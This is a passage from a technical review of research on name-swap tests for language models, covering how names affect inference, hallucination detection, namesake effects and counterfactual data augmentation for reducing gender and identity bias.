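Names can affect whether a model accepts an inference even when they are irrelevant to it. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first. For example, "India exports rice" follows from "India exports tons of rice". The inference holds for any country and any food, so replacing both should not change the model's answer.

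They compared four versions of the pairs. The first kept the original names. The second used placeholders, as in "location X exports tons of food Y". The other two used real names of the same type, either from the rarest 5% in a large collection of news or from the most common 5%. The table gives each model's *recall*, the share of valid inferences that it accepted:

| Names in the statements | LLaMA 65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 540B |
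|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

All three models accepted fewer valid inferences without the original names. The share of accepted inferences that were valid barely changed for LLaMA and rose slightly for GPT-3.5, so the models hadn't started answering at random. McKenna and colleagues concluded that models use names to look up whether a statement is familiar and accept familiar conclusions more readily.

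A second experiment supports this. The researchers kept the conclusion but replaced the first statement with one that didn't support it. For example, the fact that George Bush lived in Texas doesn't imply that he is a politician from Texas. GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 41% of the conclusions it had separately judged true and 19% of the others. About a tenth of the new first statements accidentally supported the conclusion, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

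The difference between rare and common names is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that the more a model has read about something, the less able it is to draw new inferences about it. But random common names also produce statements that are implausible given what the model has read, such as one in which Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples. A model with information about Helsinki may reject the conclusion because it is false, even though it follows from the premise. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped, and recall still fell from 90.8% with the original names to 58.1% with common ones.

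PaLM did worse with placeholders than with rare names, while the other two models did better. On a second dataset with longer and more varied sentences, LLaMA accepted more valid inferences with placeholders (57.3%) than with the original names (52.5%). Placeholders also make a sentence unusual, and how much that matters seems to depend on the model.

### Replacing everything at once

These three models are old, but unfamiliar names still cause some difficulty for current ones. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each article, replacing all the people, places, organizations, dates and numbers with invented ones, and compared the results of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

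All nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions when the questions required reasoning and had answers that changed with the names and numbers. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7.0 percentage points on these questions, and it lost the same amount on questions that only required finding a stated answer. The largest drop for any model on a single kind of question was 15.7 points.

When the models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the answer from the original article, so most of the errors were not recalled facts. The familiar names seem to have helped in some other way, perhaps by making it easier to keep track of who did what. The researchers also replaced dates and numbers, so the names may not account for the whole drop.

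If a claim disappears after the tester renames the person in a passage, the model may have drawn the claim from its stored knowledge, or it may have taken it from the original passage and then made a mistake with the unfamiliar version. The drops in MemoReason are small enough that repeated runs with several names should usually show which happened.

### When the altered text reads badly

If a tester replaces the answer in a passage with one that makes no sense there, a model may reject the replacement for that reason. The tester then records this as reliance on memory, even though the model's response took the passage into account. Longpre and colleagues tested this with replacements of the wrong type. When they replaced a number or date with a name or place, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data.

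Details left over from the original text can make a name swap misleading. If a passage about Astrid Lindgren is changed to be about "Yuki Ishida" but still mentions Pippi Longstocking, the model can still make claims from its stored knowledge of Lindgren, and these can appear to come from the passage. A wrong pronoun or title can cause the opposite error, because the model may treat the text as being about two people and leave out a claim it would otherwise have copied. That claim then appears to have depended on the original name.

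A grammar check alone will not catch all of this, because the sentence about London and the Washington Monument is grammatical. Tighidet and colleagues therefore used rules for each article. If a text reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the invented numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, lifespans must be plausible, and the adjective for an invented country must match its name. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the rules and questions, but people had to correct almost half of the questions and answers. The work took about two hours per article.

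A tester with less time can instead measure the damage done by the edit itself. Longpre and colleagues did this by replacing an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Nothing in the passage conflicted with the model's stored knowledge, and the researchers accepted either name. T5 still gave neither name at least 15% of the time on questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Some of those answers were other names for the same entity that exact matching had missed, but the rest show how often an edit can disturb a model without any conflict.

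The tester can also make the same kind of edit in a passage about an invented person. If the model still doesn't give the new answer, stored facts about the person can't be the reason, and the tester should look for a cue from the name, a template or a problem in the edit.

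## Training on swapped names

Developers can use name swaps to train a model as well as to test it. In *counterfactual data augmentation*, they add altered copies of training examples, such as copies with a different name, and either keep the *label* (the answer the model should learn) or correct it to fit the edit. Keeping the label when only the name changes teaches the model to ignore names, while changing the label teaches it to use whatever the edit changed.

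### From gendered words to names

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), Lu, Wu and colleagues introduced the method to reduce gender bias. They studied coreference systems, which linked "he" to occupations such as engineer more strongly than they linked "she". Their program copied every training text, replaced each gendered word in the copy with its partner from a list (he/she, actor/actress) and kept the label. For example, the copy of "The doctor ran because he is late" used "she", and the pronoun refers to the doctor in both versions.

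In one system this reduced the average gap between the male and female scores by 66%, and accuracy stayed about the same. Swapping every gendered word would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth", so Lu and colleagues left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person. This exception seems to have made the method less effective. In a small language model, swapping every gendered word removed 85% of the measured bias, but a more careful version that included the exception removed only 46%.

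Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, give the example of a text in which Tom is a powerful executive. Because "he" refers to Tom, the method leaves it unchanged. The copy is therefore identical to the original, and the training data contains "he" near "executive" twice and "she" not at all. They argue that this could strengthen the association. The rest of the data doubles too, so the association may not grow in relative terms, but the method doesn't remove it.

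### Pairing names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swapped first names as well:

1. They took first names from US Social Security records, which give the number of men and women with each name.
2. They selected the 2,500 most common names for each gender and described each name by two numbers: how many people of its main gender have it, and how many of the other.
3. They paired every man's name with a woman's name that had similar numbers.
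4. For each document, a program made a random choice with equal odds. It either swapped all the listed names and gendered words or left the document unchanged.

The program randomly chooses whether to swap the names in each document, instead of adding a swapped copy of every document. When every text has a copy, almost every word occurs an even number of times and hardly any word occurs just once, which is unlike natural text. The program chooses once per document so that a person doesn't change gender halfway through. It also uses software to check whether words such as "Rose" and "Mark" are names in a given sentence.

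Both numbers matter for the pairing. If the program paired James with a rare name such as Sybil, most texts containing "Sybil" would be former texts about men called James, and "Sybil" would simply inherit their associations. In the following example, the numbers are invented and in thousands:

| Name | People of the main gender | People of the other gender |
|---|---|---|
| James | 50 | 0 |
| Walter | 24 | 0 |
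| Jordan | 20 | 15 |
| Mary | 54 | 3 |
| Taylor | 24 | 12 |
| Ruth | 20 | 0 |

The distance between two names is the square root of (difference in the first number)² + (difference in the second number)². For James and Mary it is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The full set is:

| | Mary | Taylor | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | 5.0 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| Walter | 30.1 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Jordan | 36.1 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

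The pairing James–Mary, Walter–Ruth and Jordan–Taylor has the smallest total distance, 14, of the six ways to form three pairs. Using only the first number would pair Walter with Taylor and Jordan with Ruth, for a total of 32. A text about a man called Taylor would then become one about "Walter" with female pronouns.

Mathematicians call this *bipartite matching* because each pair has one member from each of two groups. With 2,500 names per group, there are too many combinations to try them all, but a standard algorithm called the Hungarian method finds the one with the smallest total.

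The researchers tested the method on word embeddings. They took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with a gender and measured how cleanly these still separated into male and female clusters after treatment. This separation fell by 58% for embeddings trained on news and 39% for those trained on Wikipedia. However, a classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of strongly gendered words in the Wikipedia embeddings.

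The gender associations of first names changed less than those of words such as "man" and "woman". One test measured how much more closely male first names were associated with careers, and female ones with family. In the news embeddings, this effect fell only from 1.74 to 1.45 standard deviations. In a similar test with mathematics and art, which used gendered words instead of names, the effect fell from 1.32 to about zero.

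Automatic swapping also produces strange text. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) ran this method on real biographies. It changed one person's bachelor's and master's degrees to "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another biography, it changed the name Laura to Anthony but kept "herself" in a sentence about Anthony learning to program.

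### When the label should change

Changing "he" to "she" doesn't change who ran, but other edits do change the right answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, with as few changes as possible. One editor changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. The researchers then trained an older type of neural network to tell positive reviews from negative ones:

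| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| About 3,400 original reviews | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| 1,707 original reviews and their edited versions | 81.5% | 92.0% |

The second row shows that more data alone would not have produced the improvement. Simple models trained on the original reviews had treated words such as "horror" as signs of a bad review and words such as "romantic" as signs of a good one. The editors left these words in place, so each appeared equally often with both labels in the combined data and no longer helped predict the label. BERT relied less on such shortcuts, but its accuracy on the edited reviews also rose, from 82.2% to 95.1%.

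A developer who wants a model to ignore names has to know which swaps should leave the label unchanged. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), Garg, Perot and colleagues studied this problem in models that detect toxic comments. Their original model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2%. These two sentences should get the same score, but "That's so gay" should score higher than "That's so straight" because only "gay" is a common insult. The researchers call pairs like the second *asymmetric counterfactuals*.

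They tried three remedies: replacing all identity terms with one marker, adding altered copies with the same label, and penalizing the model during training for giving a comment and its altered copy different scores. They trained with 35 identity terms and kept 12 others for testing. The table gives the average difference in the predicted probability of toxicity when they swapped terms in non-toxic comments:

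| Method | Terms used in training | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| One marker for all terms | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Altered copies | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Strong penalty for different scores | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the differences for the terms used in training but reduced them by only a sixth for other terms. The penalized model also missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and one researcher judged 27 of these to be asymmetric cases. A standard measure of overall performance hardly changed, so it would not have revealed these errors.

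Even when the penalty applied only to non-toxic comments, where asymmetric cases should be rarer, the model's scores for toxic comments also became nearly independent of the identity term, with the average difference falling from 0.241 to 0.029. A model trained to ignore names when it assesses job applicants might similarly start to ignore them when it answers questions about authors, though these small classifiers are only weak evidence about current language models.

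### Learning only what the edits change

Label-changing edits have a different weakness. Joshi and He (2021) illustrate it in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* with a picture of two children eating pizza. The description "two children are eating" becomes false if "eating" is changed to "drinking", or if "two" is changed to "three". If the training data contains only edits to the verb, "two" appears equally often in true and false descriptions, and the model may learn that numbers don't matter.

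They first analyzed a simplified mathematical model in which the label depends on several genuine signals and also correlates with an irrelevant one. Editing only some of the genuine signals makes the others look irrelevant too. Under their assumptions, if the edited signals make up less than about 77% of the genuine signals' total strength, training on the edited data gives larger errors than training without it.

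They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the edited sets contained only one kind of edit:

| Training data | Accuracy on inserted words | Accuracy on replaced words | Accuracy on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
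| Edits that replace words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on each edited set improved performance on its own kind of edit and hurt performance on the others. In a separate set of yes-or-no questions, though, training on some kinds of edit improved accuracy on others. Collecting more edited examples of the usual kind may not help much. With more than about 2,000 training examples, ordinary data gave better results than edited data on sentences from a different source. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found that edited data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

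By the same reasoning, a model trained only on passages with replaced names may learn to copy whatever name it finds and still overlook other changes. It might correctly say that Lindgren was born in Norway when the passage says so, but answer "Sweden" when the passage says she was not born in Sweden.

### Separating memory from the passage

Longpre and colleagues had already reduced a model's reliance on memory by training it on passages with replaced answers. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) extended this by training a model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. For example, they replaced "Michelangelo" with "John Locke" in a passage about the Sistine Chapel. When asked who painted the ceiling, the model gave John Locke as the answer from the passage and Michelangelo as the answer from memory.

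Their training data combined four kinds of example, built from questions that people had typed into Google:

| Passage | Number of examples | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85,540 | Original answer | Original answer |
| Answer replaced | 30,653 | Replacement | Original answer |
| Empty | 85,540 | "Unanswerable" | Original answer |
| From an unrelated question | 85,540 | "Unanswerable" | Original answer |

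The models were versions of T5 with 11 billion weights. On altered passages, accuracy at answering from the passage rose from 66.8% with ordinary training to 84.9% with training on all four kinds of example. After training without altered passages, the two-answer model recognized only 35.6% of unrelated passages as useless, compared with 99.5% when they were included. After training without empty and unrelated passages, it gave the same answer twice for 92.5% of altered passages, compared with 18.5% for the full version.

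The memory answers were less reliable. They matched the original answer for 44.7% of questions with an altered passage but only 31.1% with an empty one, although the question and the stored knowledge were the same. The researchers suggest that the model used hints in the altered passages. In one training example, "Brazil" replaces "Ukraine" but still borders Poland, Slovakia and Belarus, which reveals the original answer.

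The model also learned many of its correct memory answers during fine-tuning. For questions whose original answers had not appeared in the training set, accuracy with altered passages was only 12.7%. A model's source labels are therefore weak evidence of where its answers came from, even after training designed to make the labels accurate.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows that the kind of swap used in training strongly affects how much a model relies on names. In its task, a model chooses between options that each have a description and the name of a category, not a person. When the test moved the names to the wrong descriptions, the original model followed the name 52.7% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy by about 17 percentage points but raised this figure to 58.8%. Replacing the names with neutral strings in training left it at 51.6%, while training on names attached to the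 wrong descriptions reduced it to 6.8%. Training on misleading names teaches the model to use the description even when a name is present, which training with the names hidden does not.

### Training without swapped names

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to reduce the errors that Ladhak and colleagues had found, in which a summary gives someone the nationality their name suggests. They didn't swap any names in training. A summarization model first converts the article into lists of numbers, *e*, and then writes a summary from them. The researchers altered these numbers in the direction that most increased the model's error:

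*e*′ = *e* + ε × sign(∂loss / ∂*e*)

Here ε sets the size of the change, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each number, whichever makes the correct summary less likely. The model then had to learn to write the correct summary from *e*′. They tested it on 71,763 biographies with swapped names:

| Model and training | Wrong nationality, all names | Wrong nationality, Asian names | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-1) |
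|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary | 5.61% | 13.41% | 43.45 |
| BART, with reworded articles added | 3.96% | 8.69% | 41.91 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 1.76% | 4.42% | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5, ordinary | 0.76% | 2.39% | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.72% | 2.33% | 37.86 |

BART's error rate fell by more than two thirds. Its training contained no swapped names, so it can't simply have learned to handle the test's edits. But its summaries became less similar to the reference summaries, and Flan-T5 lost quality for almost no gain. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully examine side effects. For example, the model might have copied more of the article. Copying probably explained PEGASUS's low error rate in the earlier study.

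### What training does to the test

An *invariance test* swaps names and checks that the output stays the same. A model can pass it by losing information about people. Suppose a developer takes the question "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?", substitutes hundreds of other names and keeps the label "Sweden". A model trained on this data would answer "Sweden" for everyone, so it would score perfectly on the invariance test but be useless as a source of facts.

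Applying Hall Maudslay and colleagues' random swaps to a language model's training data would do less damage. Astrid Lindgren would have a man's first name in about half of the documents about her, so the model would see her real name with *Pippi Longstocking* about half as often. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, models learned much less about people who appeared less often.

Swapping full names between fixed partners would be worse. Each name would appear with the right birthplace half the time and the partner's birthplace the other half. Without other clues, the best the model could do is give each birthplace a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model with the correct fact could approach a loss of 0. Hall Maudslay and colleagues didn't test for lost facts about individuals. The closest measured drawback is the 27 asymmetric comments that Garg and colleagues'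 model missed.

Training on the same kind of swap as the test may also teach a model to handle the edit itself, so a high score may be weak evidence of how it treats an ordinary passage that contradicts its memory. Aharoni and colleagues used one procedure to alter both their training and test passages. Their model was more accurate on altered passages (84.9%) than on the originals (78.1%), and they suggest that it may have learned to recognize altered text. This will become harder to rule out as developers gain access to datasets built specifically for training, such as *Faithfulness-QA*.

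A test of a trained model therefore needs material that the training did not include:

| What to hold out | Example | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Names outside the 5,000 in the swap list, including other languages | The model ignores only the names it trained on |
| Facts about real people | The titles of Lindgren's books, tested before and after training | The model has lost stored knowledge |
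| Answers | Birthplaces that never appeared as answers in fine-tuning | "Memory" answers come from fine-tuning |
| Kinds of edit | A denial or a changed date in place of a changed name | The model has learned only to copy names |

The names used to test the model after training must also differ in kind from the training names. Nayeem and Rafiei measured how the number of tokens in a name affected a model's associations, and the gaps for one set of names had a correlation of 0.992 with those for a separate set. Another sample of similar names is therefore a good way to confirm such a pattern, but a weak test of whether training has removed it for other kinds of names.

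*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) trained a model to recognize hostile intent behind polite dialogue. It then consistently renamed the characters in 508 questions, after excluding questions whose answers depended on a name. The trained model was as accurate as before under two sets of new names, while its untrained version and three larger models lost 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that the trained model's answers didn't depend on familiar names. But the dialogue supplied the information the model needed, so the test couldn't show whether training had affected its stored knowledge of real people.

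## When the test credits a claim that is not grounded

The test can make a claim look grounded when the model only guessed it from a cue in the name, as when "South Korea" disappears from the output after the name Kye Ji-Su is swapped for another. A famous namesake, an invented detail or chance can cause the same mistake.

### Surnames that predict a birthplace

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens as a name cue gets stronger. The researchers generated 20,000 people with six attributes each, much as Zucchet and colleagues did, but linked surnames to attributes. With probability ρ (rho), a person's birthplace was the city assigned to their surname; otherwise, it was a city picked at random. A surname therefore gives no information about birthplace when ρ is 0 and determines it when ρ is 1.

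The researchers trained small models on 10,000 of these people. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 of them and of new people created by changing only the middle names. The models had not read about the new people, so they could only guess. This was in effect a swap with matched replacements, because each new name kept the surname and its cue.

The researchers tested whether five detection methods could separate the facts from the guesses. One measured how low a probability the model gave its own answer, and two measured how widely it spread its probabilities. The other two used its attention patterns and its internal state. Some methods worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were no longer reasonably precise. The same thing happened when the researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the invented people.

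### Why such a guess looks like knowledge

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces, each assigned to equally many surnames, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. For someone it has never read about, it gives the surname's city a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/100:

| ρ | Probability of the surname's city | *G* against random names | *G* against names with the same surname | Chance that two answers agree |
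|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 81% |

A random swap changes the surname, so the model names another city and the original claim disappears. Asking again about the same person keeps the surname, so if the surname is a strong cue, the model usually repeats its answer. It is also justifiably confident because most people with that surname do come from that city, but this confidence is based on the surname rather than on information about the person.

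Sampling the same prompt again helps identify ungrounded claims only when the cue is weak. When ρ is 0.1, the claim is 11 times as likely with the original name as with random names, but two answers rarely agree. They usually agree when ρ is 0.9, and only a comparison with other names that share the surname shows that the claim is no more likely for this particular person.

Wang and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simplified learning problem. Each example is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In some regions, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time, as an informative surname would. Elsewhere, the two labels are equally likely. The best prediction for a new point is its expected label, which is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 (or −0.98) in the predictable regions and 0 elsewhere.

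The proof concerns a method that fits every training example exactly and still generalizes well. With enough data, its output for new points approaches their expected labels. A detector that flags any output between −0.9 and 0.9 as a guess would therefore catch new points in the coin-toss region but miss those in the predictable ones. A method that only memorized would be easy to check because it would have no confidence about any new point, but it wouldn't have learned the pattern. The proof covers a type of regression that approximates very wide neural networks, so it explains the problem but doesn't show how large the problem is in a real language model.

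### Refusals under a strong cue

Wang and colleagues added questions about unfamiliar people to their models' fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the answer. They then tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. The unknown names followed the same distribution as the known ones, so the models couldn't learn to refuse whenever a surname looked unusual.

As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people. They also answered fewer questions about known people correctly, mostly because they refused questions whose answers were in their training data. Whether a model answered or refused therefore became a worse sign of whether it had stored the relevant knowledge.

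Larger models did no better, but the models tested ranged only from about 100 million to 1 billion weights. In a smaller follow-up, teaching the models to refuse questions about one attribute had almost no effect on how they answered questions about the others. Commercial chatbots decline a much wider range of questions, so their refusals may hold up better against name cues.

### Indirect evidence from GPT-5

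Nobody can set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used a substitute. They put questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models. They ran each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then estimated how closely Wikipedia associates the people and things in the question with those in the answer:

association = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

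The models answered more consistently and reported higher confidence when this association was stronger. The detection methods also became worse at identifying wrong answers from the two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. On the fifth of questions with the strongest association, most methods did barely better than chance.

One of the researchers' examples shows that this association is not a name cue. When asked which academic society had elected "computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve" in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" had an association of 0.0785 with the wrong answer, about eight times its association with the correct one (0.0099). Adve's name had almost no association with either.

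A name swap would probably correctly identify this as a template claim. If the tester replaced Adve with another computer scientist and kept the job title, the model would probably still name the same association. The GPT-5 results are good evidence that familiar associations make models confident, but they don't show how often a name supplies the association.

### What models infer from real names

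Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) provide more direct evidence in *NameBERT*. They asked models to guess a nationality from a full name alone, using the names of about 4,000 academics spread evenly over 99 countries, with nationalities inferred from the academics' employers. GPT-5 chose the right country 58.6% of the time, compared with about 1% for blind guessing. Its accuracy rose to 79.1% when they merged the countries into 12 groups, since many errors were between neighbors such as Russia and Ukraine. GPT-5 may have recognized some of the academics, but most of these answers probably came from name cues.

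However, a strong cue doesn't necessarily distort a model's errors. Ming and colleagues looked at the 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answers are people's names. GPT-4o answered 33.6% of them correctly, and its wrong names had largely the same mix of origins as the correct ones. If it had tended to replace forgotten Japanese names with English ones, English names would have been overrepresented among its wrong answers. The researchers were more concerned that accuracy differed between the groups.

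*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found a similar pattern when models invented authors for academic papers. Chinese names made up 17.3% of the invented names and 16.2% of the names in the underlying data. Among the exceptions, DeepSeek produced Korean names 1.79 times as often as expected.

These results are reassuring about one kind of bias, but they don't contradict Wang and colleagues. In both analyses the name is the model's answer, whereas in a name swap it is part of the question. The mix of origins could also stay the same if the model were guessing from a cue, giving a Japanese name whenever the question suggested one.

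### Names in place of nationalities

A name can also bring in a stereotype. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, started from BBQ, a benchmark containing questions that a model should decline to answer. In one example, a real estate agent is selling the homes of an Indian family and an Iraqi family, and the question is which home is hard to sell because it smells. Nothing in the text indicates which, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers replaced the nationalities with first names, here Santhosh and Hussein. They collected ten names for each of 68 nationalities and produced 9,240 altered prompts.

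They scored bias as

bias = (2 × stereotyped answers − all answers other than "unknown") / all answers other than "unknown"

This is 0 if half of the wrong answers fit the stereotype and 1 if all of them do. The share that fits is therefore (1 + bias)/2, which gives these results for the questions without enough information:

| Model | Wrong answers, nationality stated | Wrong answers, names only | Share that fit the stereotype, nationality stated | Share that fit the stereotype, names only |
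|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 3% | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 14% | 77% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet | 18% | 12% | 80% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku | 62% | 59% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 6% | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% | 15% | 68% | 59% |

With names alone, the models made somewhat fewer errors, and the errors followed the stereotype much less often. The names still had some effect, since all six shares stayed above 50%. The researchers note that many names occur in several countries, which would weaken the cue. Newer models may also behave differently.

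A tester could mistake this remaining effect for knowledge. The comparison also suggests a control for when good matched names are hard to find. The tester can state the nationality in every version of the prompt, for example by asking about "the Swedish author Astrid Lindgren" and then "the Swedish author Tomás Arriaga". Any claim that follows from being Swedish should then survive the swap. This doesn't control for age, social class or anything else the name suggests, and a Spanish name for a Swedish author may affect the answer.

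### A famous person with the same name

Sometimes a name suggests a particular person instead of a group. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, showed this for models that are now several generations old. They gave GPT-2 XL the start of a sentence that ended in a first name and recorded its most likely next word:

| First name | After "A new report from CNN says that" | After "A newly published biography of" | After "I want to introduce you to my best friend," |
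|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump (99.0%) | Trump (93.2%) | Trump (34.1%) |
| Hillary | Clinton (91.6%) | Clinton (82.9%) | Clinton (46.5%) |
| Elizabeth | Warren (90.1%) | Taylor (17.1%) | No surname |
| Marco | Rubio (98.1%) | Polo (68.4%) | No surname |

The sentence and the model's training data help determine whether the model produces a namesake, and which one. GPT-2, trained on web pages, supplied the surnames of people in the news far more often than the original GPT, trained on fiction.

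The researchers then had the models continue "Donald is a" 50 times, and did the same with about 200 other first names. They removed the names from the texts and trained simple classifiers to tell which of two names of the same sex a text was about. For GPT-2 XL, the average score was 0.55, where guessing would give about 0.5, but the score was 0.97 for Bernie, 0.92 for Donald and 0.87 for Hillary. The classifiers also did well on Virginia (0.77) and Irma (0.74), probably because Virginia is also a state and Irma was also a hurricane.

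These prompts weren't about anyone in particular, so the model had no correct information about "Donald" to use. Yet the descriptions would do well in a matching test, because a reader could easily tell them apart. A successful match therefore shows that the name affected the text, but not that the model had information about the right person.

Famous namesakes also affected models' answers about supplied texts. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short reading questions about two people, then swapped the two names. A model that follows the text should choose whoever now has the same role as its original answer. RoBERTa-large chose the person in the other role in 9.8% of cases on average, and in 34.6% of cases involving the name Hillary. A version trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles full of ordinary first names, did so in 2.5% of cases. The researchers suggest that training on names that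 refer to nobody in particular weakened the names' association with famous people.

There seems to be no direct replication on current models, but Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, offers related evidence. To predict the nationality of a name, Inoshita had a model list up to four famous people with the same or a similar name. A second prompt did the same for athletes and entertainers, and Inoshita then took a vote among the nationalities on the two lists to choose the answer. This method was right for 81.7% of names across 99 countries, well above the accuracy of asking directly.

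Current models can therefore use namesakes to interpret a name, and namesakes may be part of some name cues. But Inoshita explicitly prompted the models to do this, so the result doesn't show that they do it unprompted. If the name belonged to someone famous, the model could also have listed that person among the namesakes.

A model can make specific claims about a person that are really true of a namesake. Suppose it describes an unknown Donald Hale as a combative businessman. If the tester replaces him with Kevin Marsh, an equally American name, the claim disappears, so the test counts it as grounded even though the replacement is matched on nationality, sex and age. The tester can catch this mistake by changing one part of the name at a time. If the model also describes Donald Marsh as a combative businessman, but not Kevin Hale, the claim comes from the first name.

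### Inventions that differ for every name

A model can also produce a false positive without using any cue or namesake. Suppose it names *The Lighthouse Summer*, a book that doesn't exist, in 90% of its answers about Margit Sandell and in 0.1% of its answers about anyone else. The score is then ln(0.90/0.001) = 6.8, about as high as the score for Lindgren and *Pippi Longstocking*.

If the model invents a different title for each Swedish author, *The Lighthouse Summer* is as rare with Swedish names as with random ones, so matching the names doesn't change its score. Matching does remove the effect of the name cue. Using the probabilities from the Lindgren calculation, the claim that Sandell was born in Sweden scores 3.4 against random names and 0 against Swedish ones.

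Running the prompt again exposes an invented claim only if the claim changes between runs. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that change between runs, but consistent errors were just as common or more so. The study covers wrong answers in general, but if the same is true of biographies, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of inventions as models grow.

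The consistent errors often differed between models, and adding information from a second model's internal state made them easier to detect. A tester without access to internal states can ask several unrelated models. If they all name the same unusual book, they are very unlikely to have invented it independently. This doesn't work for a claim like "this person is Swedish", because every model can guess it from the name. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a model invented its answer, since the other models may lack the fact.

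Leading models may make up biographies less often than this example suggests. In Li and Shi's tests with nonexistent people, the few answers that the test wrongly credited came mainly from smaller open models. The leading models almost always declined to describe these people, though the prompt explicitly allowed them to answer "unknown".

Li and Shi also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two entities they knew more about, with "neither" as an option. In 684 pairs of one invented and one known entity, a model preferred the invented one only once. When both were invented, the models answered "neither" at least 95% of the time. This question is an easy first check, although the models' rankings of familiar names revealed little about what each model individually knew.

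The check is less accurate for real entities. When a model had shown knowledge of one entity and not the other, it picked the right one 63% to 74% of the time, and often answered "neither". The check also can't detect an invented detail about someone the model recognizes.

The most direct control is to score the model's most common claims about nonexistent people too, and check that the subject's score stands out. The tester can also check a single claim against a reliable record. If a specific claim that nobody could guess turns out to be true, the model almost certainly didn't invent it. If the claim is false, the model may have invented it or learned it from a text that was wrong.

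### Claims that come and go

The simplest reason the test credits an ungrounded claim is chance. Suppose a model calls people "a natural leader" in 30% of its descriptions, whatever the name. A tester who notices the phrase in one description and then swaps the name once has a 70% chance of seeing it disappear. Even with five replacement names, run once each, the phrase will be missing from all five descriptions 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The tester can catch this mistake by rerunning the original prompt several times, since the phrase will usually be missing from those descriptions too.

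The amount of chance variation depends on the model and on what it has to decide. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites measurements by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who gave pairs of identical prompts to a clinical agent, a model that chooses medical actions. The agent's choice changed in 8.7% of pairs overall, but the rate was 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

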